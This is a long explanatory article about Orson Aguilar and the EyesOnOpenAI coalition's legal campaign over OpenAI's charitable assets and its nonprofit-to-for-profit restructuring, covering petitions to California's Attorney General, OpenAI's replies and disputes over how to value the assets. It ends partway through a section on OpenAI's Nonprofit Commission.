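# Orson Aguilar and the EyesOnOpenAI campaign over OpenAI's charitable assets

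## Orson Aguilar, OpenAI's nonprofit and the start of the coalition

Orson Aguilar is the founding president and chief executive of LatinoProsperity, a nonprofit that works to close the wealth gap between Latino and white households in the United States. He also helps lead EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 California foundations, nonprofits and labor unions. Since January 2025 the coalition has pressed California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets, meaning property that a charity may use only for its stated purpose. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity, and a charity still controls the company. The question of how much of the business counts as charitable property therefore involves hundreds of billions of dollars.

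Aguilar and Catherine Bracy, the founder and chief executive of the nonprofit TechEquity, set out the campaign's aims in a July guest commentary, CalMatters' *Why California’s attorney general must continue the investigation into OpenAI* (2025). They asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to review whether OpenAI had complied with charity law and to put a fair value on the nonprofit's assets. All assets unrelated to governance would then go to a new, fully independent charity, while OpenAI's existing nonprofit would keep overseeing the company under a truly independent board. A year later, in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Aguilar and Bracy (2026) took a further coalition demand to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates stock offerings. They urged it to pause OpenAI's planned public share sale, or attach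 conditions to it, until the company fully disclosed the risks in its governance.

### Aguilar's career before the campaign

Aguilar grew up in the Los Angeles neighborhood of Boyle Heights, where his Guatemalan immigrant parents raised three children in a two-bedroom apartment. He told Hispanic Executive that nobody around him had a college degree, and he attributes his asthma to the train yards, freeways and factories nearby. He studied psychology at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and earned a master's degree at the University of Texas.

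He then spent about twenty years at the Greenlining Institute, an Oakland nonprofit whose name reverses "redlining", the old practice of refusing loans to minority neighborhoods. He came up through its leadership academy, became president around 2008 and left at the end of April 2019. Much of the work was bargaining with regulated companies. When it announced his departure, the institute credited him with community benefit agreements with City National, Cathay Bank, Union Bank and Flagstar Bank, worth tens of millions of dollars in investment. In these agreements, banks promise loans, investment or services to particular communities. Banks often sign them when they want approval for a merger, because regulators weigh a bank's record in poorer neighborhoods and community groups can object.

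Greenlining used similar methods elsewhere. It worked with the California Public Utilities Commission and the power companies to protect low-income customers from shut-offs and to get bills in Spanish and Chinese from the utility PG&E. It also fought several corporate mergers, including the one AT&T and T-Mobile proposed in 2011. Even so, Bank of America and J.P. Morgan Chase both asked Aguilar to serve on advisory boards.

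The OpenAI campaign had similar leverage to that work, since OpenAI also wanted to do something it could not complete over a public official's objection. But in a community benefit agreement, a private company commits some of its own money, whereas Aguilar's coalition holds that OpenAI's charitable assets already belong to the public. A voluntary gift from the company, however large, would therefore not resolve the coalition's complaint.

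The dates of his next jobs are less certain. After Greenlining he went to UnidosUS, a national Latino civil rights organization. GreenLatinos' *Orson Aguilar* says he oversaw economic policy work there aimed at Congress and the state legislatures. By about 2021 he was senior director of public affairs at Oportun, a lender whose customers often have no credit score. Artificial intelligence was already part of that job. Oportun and the National Community Reinvestment Coalition issued a joint statement on fair lending as AI automated more of the financial system. Innovate Public Schools' *Orson Aguilar* suggests he was still at Oportun when he joined the board of a California education nonprofit in June 2022.

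According to Luz Media's *Orson Aguilar*, Aguilar was also executive director of the UnidosUS Action Fund, a sister organization that endorses political candidates. He had left that post by April 2024, when the fund was issuing statements from another executive director, Rafael Collazo.

LatinoProsperity seems to have started operating at about the same time. According to tax data on the website Siviq, its assets grew from zero at the beginning of 2024 to $397,019 at the end, and it paid Aguilar $20,000 as president. The group usually focuses on household wealth. A study Aguilar co-wrote, announced in LatinoProsperity's *New Report Finds Latino Wealth Gap in California is More Than Twice the National Average*, found that Latino households in California held 11% of the wealth of white households, compared with 27% nationally. An organization this small and new could hardly have taken on OpenAI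 by itself.

### OpenAI's structure from 2015 to 2024

OpenAI, Inc., the charity at the center of the dispute, incorporated in Delaware in 2015. Its purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that does most economically valuable work better than people do. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal scholars, AI researchers and former OpenAI employees, stressed that although OpenAI is trying to build AGI, building it is not the charity's mission.

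Under its certificate of incorporation, OpenAI's property is also "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purposes, and none of its income or assets may benefit private persons. Lawyers call a breach of the second rule private inurement.

Accounts differ on why the founders chose a charity. Bracy interviewed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for a book on venture capital. In *The quest to keep OpenAI honest* (2025), an episode of The Verge's podcast Decoder, she recalled that Altman had said explicitly that he wanted to protect the technology from investors. Altman ran the startup incubator Y Combinator when OpenAI began, and knew what investors would ask for. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a center on philanthropy and nonprofits at UCLA's law school, told the journalist Garrison Lovely for Obsolete's *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan to Abandon its Nonprofit Roots* that the founders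 chose a charity because they needed to recruit talent. She cited emails from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor. In either case, OpenAI benefited from being a charity, and Aguilar and Bracy argue that it took on obligations in exchange.

Donations could not pay for the computing power that large AI models need, so in 2019 OpenAI created a capped-profit company under the charity, which limited investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their money, and any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit. Alex Heath, who hosted the Decoder episode, recalled that OpenAI's website used to advise investors to treat their money as a donation. The nonprofit's board kept ultimate control of the company and was legally required to put the mission ahead of shareholders.

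That arrangement left the charity with control over the company and a claim on whatever the company earned beyond the caps. Both were valuable but hard to price. The claim might be worth nothing if OpenAI failed, or an enormous sum if it succeeded as its founders hoped.

In November 2023 the board used its control to fire Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, backed Altman, and so did most of the staff, whose chance to sell billions of dollars in equity depended on the outcome. He returned within days, and nearly the whole board has since changed. Heath described a phone call during the crisis in which OpenAI executives told the directors that they were killing the company. One director answered, in Heath's paraphrase, that this would be perfectly in line with the board's mission. The answer was defensible as a statement of a charity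 director's duty, but it was alarming for investors, and Lovely reported that they then began to demand that OpenAI shed its nonprofit status.

Investors who put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in October 2024 could seek repayment with ten percent interest if it had not converted within two years. In December 2024 OpenAI published a plan to turn its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. OpenAI argued that investors putting in this much money wanted ordinary shares, and that a nonprofit holding a large block of them would be among the richest charities in history.

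The directors of a public benefit corporation weigh the public benefit against profit, whereas the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had to put the mission first. Under the December plan, the nonprofit would also have given up control of the company and its claim to profits above the caps in return for shares. Critics could therefore object that the nonprofit would get too little for what it gave up, or that it should not give up control at any price.

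### Why the matter falls to California's Attorney General

A charitable trust is the legal duty to use a charity's property for the charity's purpose. Directors manage the property but do not own it, and they may not use it for something else just because that would be more profitable. Chan Loui considered the December plan a change of purpose, which OpenAI would have to justify in court. Michael Dorff, also of UCLA's law school, called that a steep burden, since a charity must show that its old mission is no longer viable.

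Unlike an ordinary company, a charity has no shareholders who can sue when its directors misuse its property. Its beneficiaries are the public, or in OpenAI's case all of humanity, and the law generally leaves it to a state's attorney general to act for them. In the spring of 2025, Dorff saw Musk's lawsuit and action by the attorneys general of California and Delaware as the only ways to enforce OpenAI's mission. Aguilar's coalition could not realistically bring the case itself, which explains why so much of its effort has gone into persuading one official.

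Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, has authority because OpenAI incorporated there, and Bonta has authority because OpenAI has its headquarters in California. Fortune reported in April 2025 that OpenAI needed approval from both, and that Bonta oversees charities in California to ensure that they use their assets for their original purpose. Chan Loui said that a charity must notify the California office of any significant transaction, but that the law sets no deadline for the Attorney General to respond. OpenAI, however, did have a deadline, because half of a $40 billion funding round it arranged in March 2025 depended on finishing the conversion by the end of that year.

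### How the coalition formed

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had worked on the change quietly before details leaked. Newspapers covered the leaks in autumn 2024. On Decoder, Aguilar and Bracy traced the coalition to that time, when nonprofit leaders across California were reading the same articles about OpenAI leaving its nonprofit roots. The leaders worried about the technology, but they treated the plan mainly as a question of charity law. California had faced a similar question in the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies and had to leave their charitable assets to the public.

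LatinoProsperity's main partner was the San Francisco Foundation, a Bay Area grantmaker led by Fred Blackwell. The two announced the coalition's first letter to Bonta on January 29, 2025, in the foundation's *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI’s Charitable Assets* (2025). The foundation brought money, staff and a reputation in Sacramento that a year-old nonprofit could not have had. Its chief impact officer, Judith Bell, has also been one of the coalition's main voices on the health insurer cases. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026), she argued from those cases that a nonprofit's assets belong to the public, not to its founders or executives.

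Bracy signed the January letter for TechEquity and has since written and spoken for the campaign alongside Aguilar. Before joining, she had interviewed Altman herself and had a knowledge of startup finance that few people in philanthropy share.

Leaders of 27 organizations signed that first letter. Several ran large grantmakers, including the James Irvine Foundation, the Weingart Foundation, and two foundations created through the health conversions of the 1990s, the California Endowment and the California Wellness Foundation. Others came from civil rights and community organizing groups, such as the Asian Law Caucus and PICO California, a faith-based network. Julián Castro, a former US housing secretary, signed for the Latino Community Foundation. Innovate Public Schools, where Aguilar sits on the board, also signed.

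No labor union signed in January. By the time the coalition filed a formal petition in April 2025, the Teamsters' public affairs council in California, the food workers' union UFCW and United Domestic Workers had joined, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. The foundation counted more than fifty organizations, while Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) reported about 60. Later counts have varied between those figures, and Aguilar and Bracy gave "over 50" in July 2026.

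Other critics of the restructuring, the signers of Not for Private Gain, cared most about who would control AGI, and some people close to OpenAI thought that a campaign about asset values missed the point. One former employee told Lovely that most of the nonprofit and philanthropic world does not care about AI safety. Still, in August 2025 the coalition, newly named EyesOnOpenAI, joined Not for Private Gain's lead authors and the watchdog group The Midas Project in organizing an open letter that demanded more transparency from OpenAI.

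Sources describe Aguilar's role differently. Encode (2025), a youth-led AI advocacy group that publicized the August letter, called him co-chair. The Chronicle of Philanthropy and Lovely both called him a leader of the coalition. The coalition's press releases usually call him a member, as does the note beneath his 2026 commentary with Bracy. The San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up* on the restructuring describes a coalition that the foundation "helps lead". Co-leader fits Aguilar best, since he shares the work with Blackwell and Bracy but has represented the group from the beginning. By April 2025, he, Blackwell and Castro had met with OpenAI executives together. The executives were "very eager to get our thoughts on mission," Aguilar told Lovely, but shared no details of their plan.

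## The legal complaint to California's Attorney General and OpenAI's reply

### The January letter and the April petition

The first page of the coalition's January letter to Bonta, the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action* (2025), is misdated January 29, 2024. The later pages have the right year, and the signers quoted a plan that OpenAI published on December 27, 2024. No earlier letter from the coalition is known. The signers seem to have been in a hurry, since one footnote ends with "CITE" instead of a reference.

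The coalition asked Bonta to investigate whether OpenAI's past operations and new plan complied with charity law. They also wanted him to go to court to stop the restructuring until the charitable assets were independently valued and governed. Although they thanked Bonta for his "current investigation", they also urged him to start one. They said Musk's lawsuit argued persuasively that a company gains an unfair advantage if it enjoys tax-exempt status and donations in its early years and switches to a for-profit model once profits are near. OpenAI later emphasized the overlap between its critics and Musk.

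The formal complaint followed on April 9. In the San Francisco Foundation's 29-page *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the coalition asked for a forensic accounting of OpenAI's assets and a lawsuit to halt the restructuring and move the assets to independent charities. Bloomberg Law described the petition as a formal step that would require a response. The legal reasoning is the coalition's, and Aguilar was one of dozens of signers. His name comes second, after Blackwell's. The interim president of his old employer, the Greenlining Institute, also signed. Of the 27 January signers, 23 signed again, and the four that did not included Castro's Latino Community Foundation and the Weingart Foundation.

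OpenAI's lawyers replied on May 15 in a 13-page letter to Bonta, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). Ten days earlier, OpenAI had dropped the most contested part of its plan and announced that its nonprofit would keep control, so the letter defended a different plan from the one the petitioners had attacked.

### Which of OpenAI's assets are charitable

The petitioners began with California case law, under which a charity holds everything it owns in charitable trust. A charity may not switch to a different purpose just because the new one is also worthwhile. They cited *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), in which a state appeals court ruled that a charity that had long run a hospital could not spend its assets on medical clinics, however desirable the clinics might be.

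The petitioners then had to show that California could enforce this rule against a Delaware corporation. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the state of incorporation governs matters such as bylaws and board meetings. They argued that charitable assets are an exception when another state has a closer connection to them, and OpenAI's nonprofit built up its assets in California. California law also lets the Attorney General question people under oath and demand a charity's records. OpenAI's lawyers declined to argue the point, writing that such questions were "not profitably addressed" while OpenAI was cooperating with both attorneys general.

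The main disagreement was over what counted as charitable assets. The petitioners included everything the nonprofit had in 2019, when it created the capped-profit company: its staff, research, computing resources and donations, the last of which came to almost $50 million in 2018 alone. The research included GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT. On this view, the business OpenAI later built grew out of charitable property.

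OpenAI's lawyers replied that the nonprofit had sold those assets for a fair price. It received a capped equity stake in the new company, equal to the assets' market value according to an independent valuation requested by the board. It also kept its residual stake in profits above the caps. Since then, the lawyers wrote, the nonprofit's charitable assets have consisted mainly of these two stakes, and nobody has diverted them to private use. The lawyers accepted only for the sake of argument that a charitable trust existed, because a version of that question was at issue in Musk's lawsuit.

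If the price was fair, this is a good answer, because a charity that sells a building at market value has to protect the money but has no further claim on the building. But the lawyers did not disclose the amount of the valuation or who did it, and the petitioners had asked Bonta to find out whether the parties had negotiated the 2019 terms at arm's length. A fair price in 2019 would also not explain what happened to the nonprofit's stake afterwards. The contracts were not fully public, so the petitioners relied on press reports. They described a deal in which Microsoft would take 75 percent of profits until it recovered its $13 billion, then 49 percent up to a cap of about $92 billion, while the nonprofit received 2 percent. OpenAI's lawyers replied that all dealings with Microsoft had been at arm's length, but they did not give their own figures for the nonprofit's share.

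The coalition was also careless with numbers. In its press release for the petition, the San Francisco Foundation cited "up to $300 billion" in charitable assets. That was the valuation of the whole company, so it included investors' stakes, which were not charitable assets.

A smaller dispute was over whether OpenAI had reported the 2019 transfer to the Attorney General, as the petitioners said it should have. OpenAI's lawyers said it had, citing an annual registration form dated November 30, 2020, about twenty months after OpenAI announced the new company. Bonta's office could check this in its own files.

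### Control, open source and private inurement

The petitioners conceded that the 2019 structure was "technically acceptable" because the nonprofit's board controlled the new company. They relied on federal tax cases in which a charity's tax exemption depended on whether it kept control of a business it ran with for-profit partners. They argued that OpenAI's nonprofit formally controlled the company but had lost control in practice.

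Their main evidence was the failed attempt to fire Altman in November 2023. They quoted three scholars of nonprofit law, including Chan Loui, who said it seemed that Altman "was in charge and not the board." They added that Altman had owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture capital fund with $175 million in commitments by May 2023, without telling the board. Altman gave up control of it in March 2024. The petitioners also wrote that the board learned on Twitter about the full release of GPT-2, which appears to be a mistake, because the article they cited was about the launch of ChatGPT.

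OpenAI's lawyers said the nonprofit had come out of the crisis stronger, with five new independent directors, a whistleblower hotline and a tougher policy on conflicts of interest. They were angriest about the suggestion that employees had backed Altman for money, which they called an "outrageous claim" with no support. But they overstated the petitioners' claim, which was that the staff had enormous financial stakes in the outcome, not that money was their sole motive.

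*What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* (Lovely, 2025) quotes a former employee who had signed the staff letter supporting Altman and disputed the lawyers' account. With the sale of employees' shares pending, the former employee said, "people had millions of dollars on the line, myself included." One anonymous source cannot speak for hundreds of colleagues. Still, the petitioners argued that the board could not overrule Altman and the investors, and the lawyers gave no example of the new board doing so.

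The petitioners also objected to a change in the nonprofit's stated purpose. Its 2015 certificate of incorporation committed it to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", meaning to publish its technology for anyone to use. In 2020, soon after the partnership with Microsoft began, OpenAI replaced "open source" with "distribute". The petitioners admitted that there are good arguments against releasing powerful AI openly. But they argued that OpenAI made the change for profit, and that it could not use donations made under the old purpose, or products developed with them, for the new one.

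OpenAI's lawyers did not reply to this argument, but that does not make it strong. The words "seek to" and "when applicable" had always given OpenAI a lot of discretion, and a court might find that a nonprofit worried about misuse could have kept its technology closed under the original wording. But the timing supports the petitioners, since Microsoft obtained the exclusive right to offer OpenAI's technology as a commercial service.

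The charge of private inurement rested on federal tax law, under which a charity can lose its tax exemption for inurement. The petitioners argued that investors had become the real beneficiaries of OpenAI's work. They compared OpenAI's situation to a 1979 case in which the US Tax Court found that a nonprofit merely served to subsidize the for-profit companies around it.

OpenAI's lawyers answered that private people may benefit from a charity's work without improper inurement, as when a company controlled by a charity pays its staff and investors in order to pursue the mission. They cited Mozilla, whose nonprofit foundation controls the for-profit company that makes the Firefox browser and has had partnerships with Google and Yahoo. The example shows that a charity can own a business, which the petitioners had not denied. But Google and Yahoo had search deals with Mozilla, while Microsoft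 and other investors were entitled to a share of OpenAI's profits, which is what the petitioners objected to.

OpenAI had a better argument about who should decide the tax question. In April 2025 Bonta's office had refused Musk permission to sue OpenAI on the state's behalf. According to OpenAI's lawyers, the office said then that questions of federal tax status were for the Internal Revenue Service. The petitioners had partly anticipated this objection by using the federal cases as a guide to California law. Even so, the office's position made the tax argument the part of the petition least likely to persuade Bonta.

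### The public benefit corporation and the reversal of May 5

The petitioners considered the December 2024 plan the worst breach because the nonprofit's board would give up even its formal control. They did not think turning the company into a PBC made up for this. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a substantial stake, not the public or an attorney general, can sue if a PBC's directors fail to balance profit against the public benefit. The directors also owe the public no duty regarding the benefit the company promises.

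Under the May 5 plan, the nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time for any reason. It could also veto a sale of the company or a change to its mission. These powers answered the petitioners' claim that the nonprofit would lose all control, and removed much of the case for an urgent court order. OpenAI's lawyers then accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about the plan and of trying to stop a restructuring nobody was contemplating. This was unfair because, as Lovely pointed out, the petitioners had accurately described OpenAI's plan as it was publicly understood on April 9.

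The May plan did not address the complaints about 2019, 2020 and 2023, since those concerned past conduct. It also kept the PBC, whose directors would not have to put the mission first. The power to fire directors does not change their legal duties. Lovely reported that legal scholars could not find a case where a court had held a Delaware PBC liable for neglecting its public benefit. OpenAI's lawyers described the balancing rule in their letter but did not say how anyone outside the company could enforce it.

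The nonprofit would be a large shareholder and might therefore be able to sue the PBC itself. That would help only if its board were willing to act against management, an issue already raised by Sam Altman's firing and reinstatement in November 2023. Tyler Whitmer, of the separate group Not for Private Gain, told Lovely that the May plan shifted enforcement of the mission from the attorneys general to "self interested shareholders." His group found that most of the safeguards it had identified in the old structure were still at risk, and that the caps on investors' profits would disappear. SoftBank had the right to claw back part of its investment if the restructuring failed, but its finance chief said on an earnings call that from SoftBank's point of view "nothing has really changed."

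The coalition was not satisfied with the reversal either. It met Bonta in May and sent him another letter in June, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Coalition Challenges OpenAI’s Nonprofit Governance*. It told him that keeping the nonprofit in charge was not enough and repeated its demand for a separate, independent charity. It also wanted to know who ultimately controlled the charitable assets and how OpenAI was using them.

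Bonta never brought the lawsuit that the petitioners wanted, and settled the matter by agreement with OpenAI in October 2025. He sued the company in November 2026, but according to the California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), that case is about cybersecurity incidents and the unsafe testing of AI models, not charitable assets.

### Who caused the investigation and the reversal

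In the April petition, the coalition wrote that Bonta had opened his investigation in response to concerns raised "by ourselves and others." The headline of Aguilar and Bracy's 2026 commentary made a stronger claim, that "we got California to intervene". The dates do not support either claim as an account of why the investigation began.

Bonta's office wrote to OpenAI on December 6, 2024, more than seven weeks before the coalition's first letter. According to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company*, Deputy Attorney General Christopher Lamerdin asked about the restructuring plan, the value of OpenAI's assets and how it planned to transfer them out of the nonprofit. The office described this as part of an investigation already under way, and the coalition thanked Bonta for that investigation in January 2025. In the California Attorney General's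 Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, released on October 28, 2025, Bonta said the investigation had lasted a year and a half. Taken literally, that means it began in the spring of 2024.

The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2024) has a better claim to having prompted the investigation. It asked Bonta on January 9, 2024 to investigate OpenAI's charitable status, and wrote again to him and Lamerdin on March 5. By its fourth letter, on September 30, it was comparing OpenAI to Blue Cross of California, as the coalition later did. Nobody has shown that these letters prompted the investigation, but they came early enough to do so. In December 2024, Meta, a competitor of OpenAI, also urged Bonta to block the change, and Musk was trying to stop it in court.

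Delaware also acted independently of the coalition. Jennings opened her review on October 9, 2024, after news reports about OpenAI's plan, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to analyze the plan.

The coalition has a stronger case on the May 5 reversal, which OpenAI announced less than four weeks after the petition. Jennings attributed the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by herself and Bonta. OpenAI's lawyers credited discussions with both offices and "consultation with civic leaders." They did not name these leaders, but elsewhere in the letter they used almost the same phrase for the people who filed the petition. Aguilar, Blackwell and Castro had met OpenAI's executives by April, so they may well have been among those consulted.

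OpenAI was also under pressure from others that spring. Some former employees had filed a brief supporting Musk's case, and others had joined the Not for Private Gain letter, which Fortune noted came two weeks after the petition. OpenAI most likely gave way to the two attorneys general because they could block the deal, and the coalition was probably one of several groups that made it harder for the attorneys general to allow the December plan. The public record doesn't show how much the coalition added to what Bonta's staff would have done anyway.

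### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

OpenAI's May letter was hostile, unlike its private messages. Its lawyers wrote that the petitioners' positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors who stand to gain from its downfall", and they mentioned Musk nearly twenty times. Around the same time, OpenAI's representatives were emailing individual members of the coalition to propose a partnership "built on trust, transparency, and shared goals." Aguilar forwarded both documents to Lovely and complained that OpenAI was writing directly to coalition members and was "now implying that we are working with Musk".

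Later in 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, including the San Francisco Foundation, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or give evidence, were part of OpenAI's legal battle with Musk. OpenAI suggested that the recipients had some connection to him. The nonprofits called the demands far too broad and saw them as intimidation.

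Encode also received a subpoena, which asked about its financial backers and any contact with Musk, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Encode's Nathan Calvin said that Musk did not fund the group and had never spoken to it. He accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied this. In a post quoted in Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (2025), Kwon noted that Encode had sided with Musk in the lawsuit and had not fully disclosed its funding. He wrote that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone with a competing commercial interest, and that subpoenas are a normal way to gather information in litigation.

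That explanation is reasonable for a group that had intervened in the case, but less so for the San Francisco Foundation. The coalition had cited Musk's lawsuit with approval in January and used his $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI's nonprofit as a minimum valuation in April, but anyone could cite these public facts without knowing him. Judith Bell told NBC that the foundation's own work in philanthropy had led it to criticize OpenAI. She said OpenAI was in effect one of the largest nonprofits in history and had built up its assets for the explicit purpose of benefiting humanity.

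## The case for an independent foundation, and OpenAI's own philanthropy

The coalition wanted OpenAI's charitable assets to go to new or existing charities that were fully independent of OpenAI. In the April 2025 petition, which the San Francisco Foundation published, the signers called for a full accounting of everything the nonprofit had received, spent, invested and developed, and for a fair market valuation of all of it before the transfer. Recipients would need a strong board, a track record, and enough distance from OpenAI's managers and investors to act against their wishes.

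The petitioners wanted more than a fair price, because they believed the nonprofit's board could no longer stand up to Altman. Such a board could receive the right amount and still spend it however suited the company.

After OpenAI promised in May that its nonprofit would keep control, Aguilar and Bracy narrowed their demand. In CalMatters that July, they asked only for the transfer of assets "unrelated to governance", so the nonprofit would keep its power over the company but give up its money. That would remove one conflict of interest, since directors whose charity owns a lot of OpenAI stock have a reason to worry about the share price when they make decisions about safety. But unless OpenAI paid its costs, the nonprofit would have no money to oversee a very rich company.

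### The health insurance precedent

The model for an independent foundation came from California's health insurers. In January 1993 Blue Cross of California, then a nonprofit, moved most of its managed care business into its for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint. The Attorney General and the Department of Corporations, which regulated health plans, pressured Blue Cross into putting more than $3 billion in cash and shares into two independent charities, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation. Health Net likewise had to set up the California Wellness Foundation when it became a for-profit company. In its January 2025 letter, the coalition counted more than 60 such foundations across the country, with about $10 billion in initial funding.

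The California Endowment and the California Wellness Foundation both signed the petition. Richard Tate, who runs the Wellness Foundation, said in the San Francisco Foundation's press release that his foundation exists because past attorneys general made sure that Californians, not wealthy shareholders, would benefit. Both foundations know from experience how the model works, but they also have an interest in it. They can fairly be described as "existing" charities with a track record, and many of the other signers are the kind of community group they fund. The petitioners named no recipients and did not rule themselves out.

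OpenAI's lawyers dismissed the comparison in a footnote. They wrote that nobody was converting the nonprofit and that the actions of the 1990s had relied on a statute that covers health facilities.

The first objection is weaker than it looks, because Blue Cross also began by moving its business into a for-profit subsidiary, much as OpenAI did in 2019, and still ended up funding two foundations. The second objection is stronger. In 1996 California passed a law requiring public input, an independent assessment of fair market value and the Attorney General's written consent before a health care charity can convert. That was three years after the Blue Cross transfer, so regulators could hardly have relied on the law from the start. But it doesn't apply to an AI company, so Bonta had only general charity law to work with. He also had no counterpart to the Department of Corporations, whose authority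 over health plans gave the state additional leverage over Blue Cross.

Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that OpenAI's nonprofit and its company, which have largely the same board, are "tied together, not just at the hips but at the ankles." She contrasted this with the earlier deals, which produced foundations governed separately from the companies that had generated the money.

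### What the charitable assets were worth

Both sides have used large numbers that measure different things.

| Figure | Date | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $157 billion | October 2024 | Investors' valuation of the whole company |
| $97.4 billion | February 2025 | The offer by Musk and other investors for the nonprofit's assets, including control |
| $300 billion | March 2025 | Investors' valuation of the whole company |
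| $130 billion | October 2025 | The nonprofit's 26 percent stake, not counting control |
| Up to $1 trillion | July 2026 | Possible valuation of the whole company in a public share sale |

The petitioners' minimum of $97.4 billion is easier to defend than the "up to $300 billion" in the coalition's press release, because it matches an offer for the nonprofit's own holdings. OpenAI's lawyers called that offer a "sham bid" from a competitor and said it was also irrelevant because the nonprofit was no longer giving up control.

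Buyers pay extra for control because it lets them decide what a company does, and the petitioners themselves insisted that any valuation include the nonprofit's right to direct OpenAI. Once the nonprofit was keeping that right, a bid that included it was no longer a proper minimum price for the rest.

A stake of 26 percent worth $130 billion implies a company worth $500 billion. The stake was worth a third more than Musk had offered, but only because OpenAI's valuation had risen so much since his offer. At the March 2025 valuation of $300 billion, 26 percent would have been worth $78 billion, about $19 billion below the petitioners' minimum. That gap doesn't show that the nonprofit got too little, because Musk also wanted control, which the nonprofit kept. If the nonprofit's financial claims were worth $78 billion that spring, the other $19 billion would be roughly the price of that control.

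Before the restructuring, the nonprofit held a capped stake in OpenAI and a claim on profits above everyone's caps. The company did not expect to make any profit until 2029, so a small change in assumptions about the distant future could move the value of that claim by tens of billions of dollars. Aguilar and Bracy wrote in 2026 that no independent appraiser had confirmed that the nonprofit's new 26 percent stake was fair, and the coalition has since demanded a new valuation. If OpenAI reaches a value of $1 trillion, a 26 percent stake would be worth $260 billion.

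Other critics thought that no price could make up for the nonprofit's loss of control. A former OpenAI employee asked Obsolete's readers to imagine a nonprofit in 1943 that had a mission to make nuclear technology benefit humanity and a controlling interest in the Manhattan Project, and to consider how much money it should sell that interest for. Michael Dorff of UCLA said he could see no sum that would let OpenAI's nonprofit pursue its mission better than control did. His colleague Rose Chan Loui called the nonprofit's position "priceless".

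This is a serious objection to the April petition, in which the coalition put a minimum price on assets that included control. The objection is much weaker against the July proposal, which would leave control with the nonprofit, so the remaining question would be who should spend the money.

### Aguilar's case and the charity's purpose

Aguilar has spent his career working on household wealth and access to credit, but his comments on OpenAI are mostly about ownership. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that if OpenAI's conversion succeeded without real accountability, social entrepreneurs would learn that nonprofit status was "just a temporary convenience". In his view, they could use it to attract talent and trust, then cash out once their organizations became valuable.

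In CalMatters, he and Bracy credited AI with helping people adapt to climate change, detect deadly diseases and save time, and blamed it for unemployment, wrongful incarceration, misinformation and rising greenhouse gas emissions. They argued that the good outcomes would be much more likely if a fully independent nonprofit held OpenAI's charitable assets, but did not explain how. A foundation could pay for retraining, legal help or independent research, but it could not tell OpenAI what to release.

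The coalition's joint texts are more explicit about inequality. In the January letter, which Aguilar co-signed, the coalition wrote that AI should serve California's communities, "particularly those most vulnerable to systemic inequities." Fred Blackwell said much the same in the San Francisco Foundation's announcement. The petition's signers included groups that work on low wages, fair housing and prisoners' rights.

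Grants for such causes are hard to reconcile with the petitioners' own legal argument that a charity's assets must serve its particular purpose, however desirable another use might be. The former employee raised this problem about OpenAI's philanthropy, telling Obsolete that billions for science and education in California would be great but were "not its mission". Chan Loui considered a typical corporate foundation either an abandonment of the original purpose or "a big stretch" of it. The same reasoning applies to the coalition's proposal, though neither was criticizing the coalition.

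The size of the problem depends on which statement of purpose governs. The 2020 version lets the nonprofit support educational and economic initiatives related to AGI, so retraining workers who lost their jobs to AI would fit fairly easily. But the petitioners argued that the 2020 wording could not apply to assets the nonprofit already had. The 2015 version covers "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". On the petitioners' theory, the oldest assets could pay for safety research or free access to AI tools, but probably not for job training, and certainly not for housing.

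The health foundations had an easier time justifying their grants, because funding clinics and public health follows naturally from a health insurer's purpose. Aguilar's coalition could answer that a mission to benefit all of humanity must include the people AI harms. That is a reasonable reading, but it would make it harder for the coalition to object when OpenAI spends money on the same people.

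### OpenAI's Nonprofit Commission

OpenAI proposed to keep the assets and give more money away. Under its December 2024 plan, published before the coalition's first letter, the nonprofit would fund work in health care, education and science. In April 2025, OpenAI announced a temporary commission to advise on this philanthropy.

Daniel Zingale, a former adviser to three California governors, convened the group. The other members were Dolores Huerta, who co-founded the United Farm Workers union; Monica Lozano, a former newspaper publisher and foundation president; Robert Ross, who had led the California Endowment for two decades; and Jack Oliver, a lawyer who once co-chaired the anti-poverty group ONE. Zingale had also worked at the Endowment. Its current president signed the coalition's petition six days before OpenAI named the advisers.

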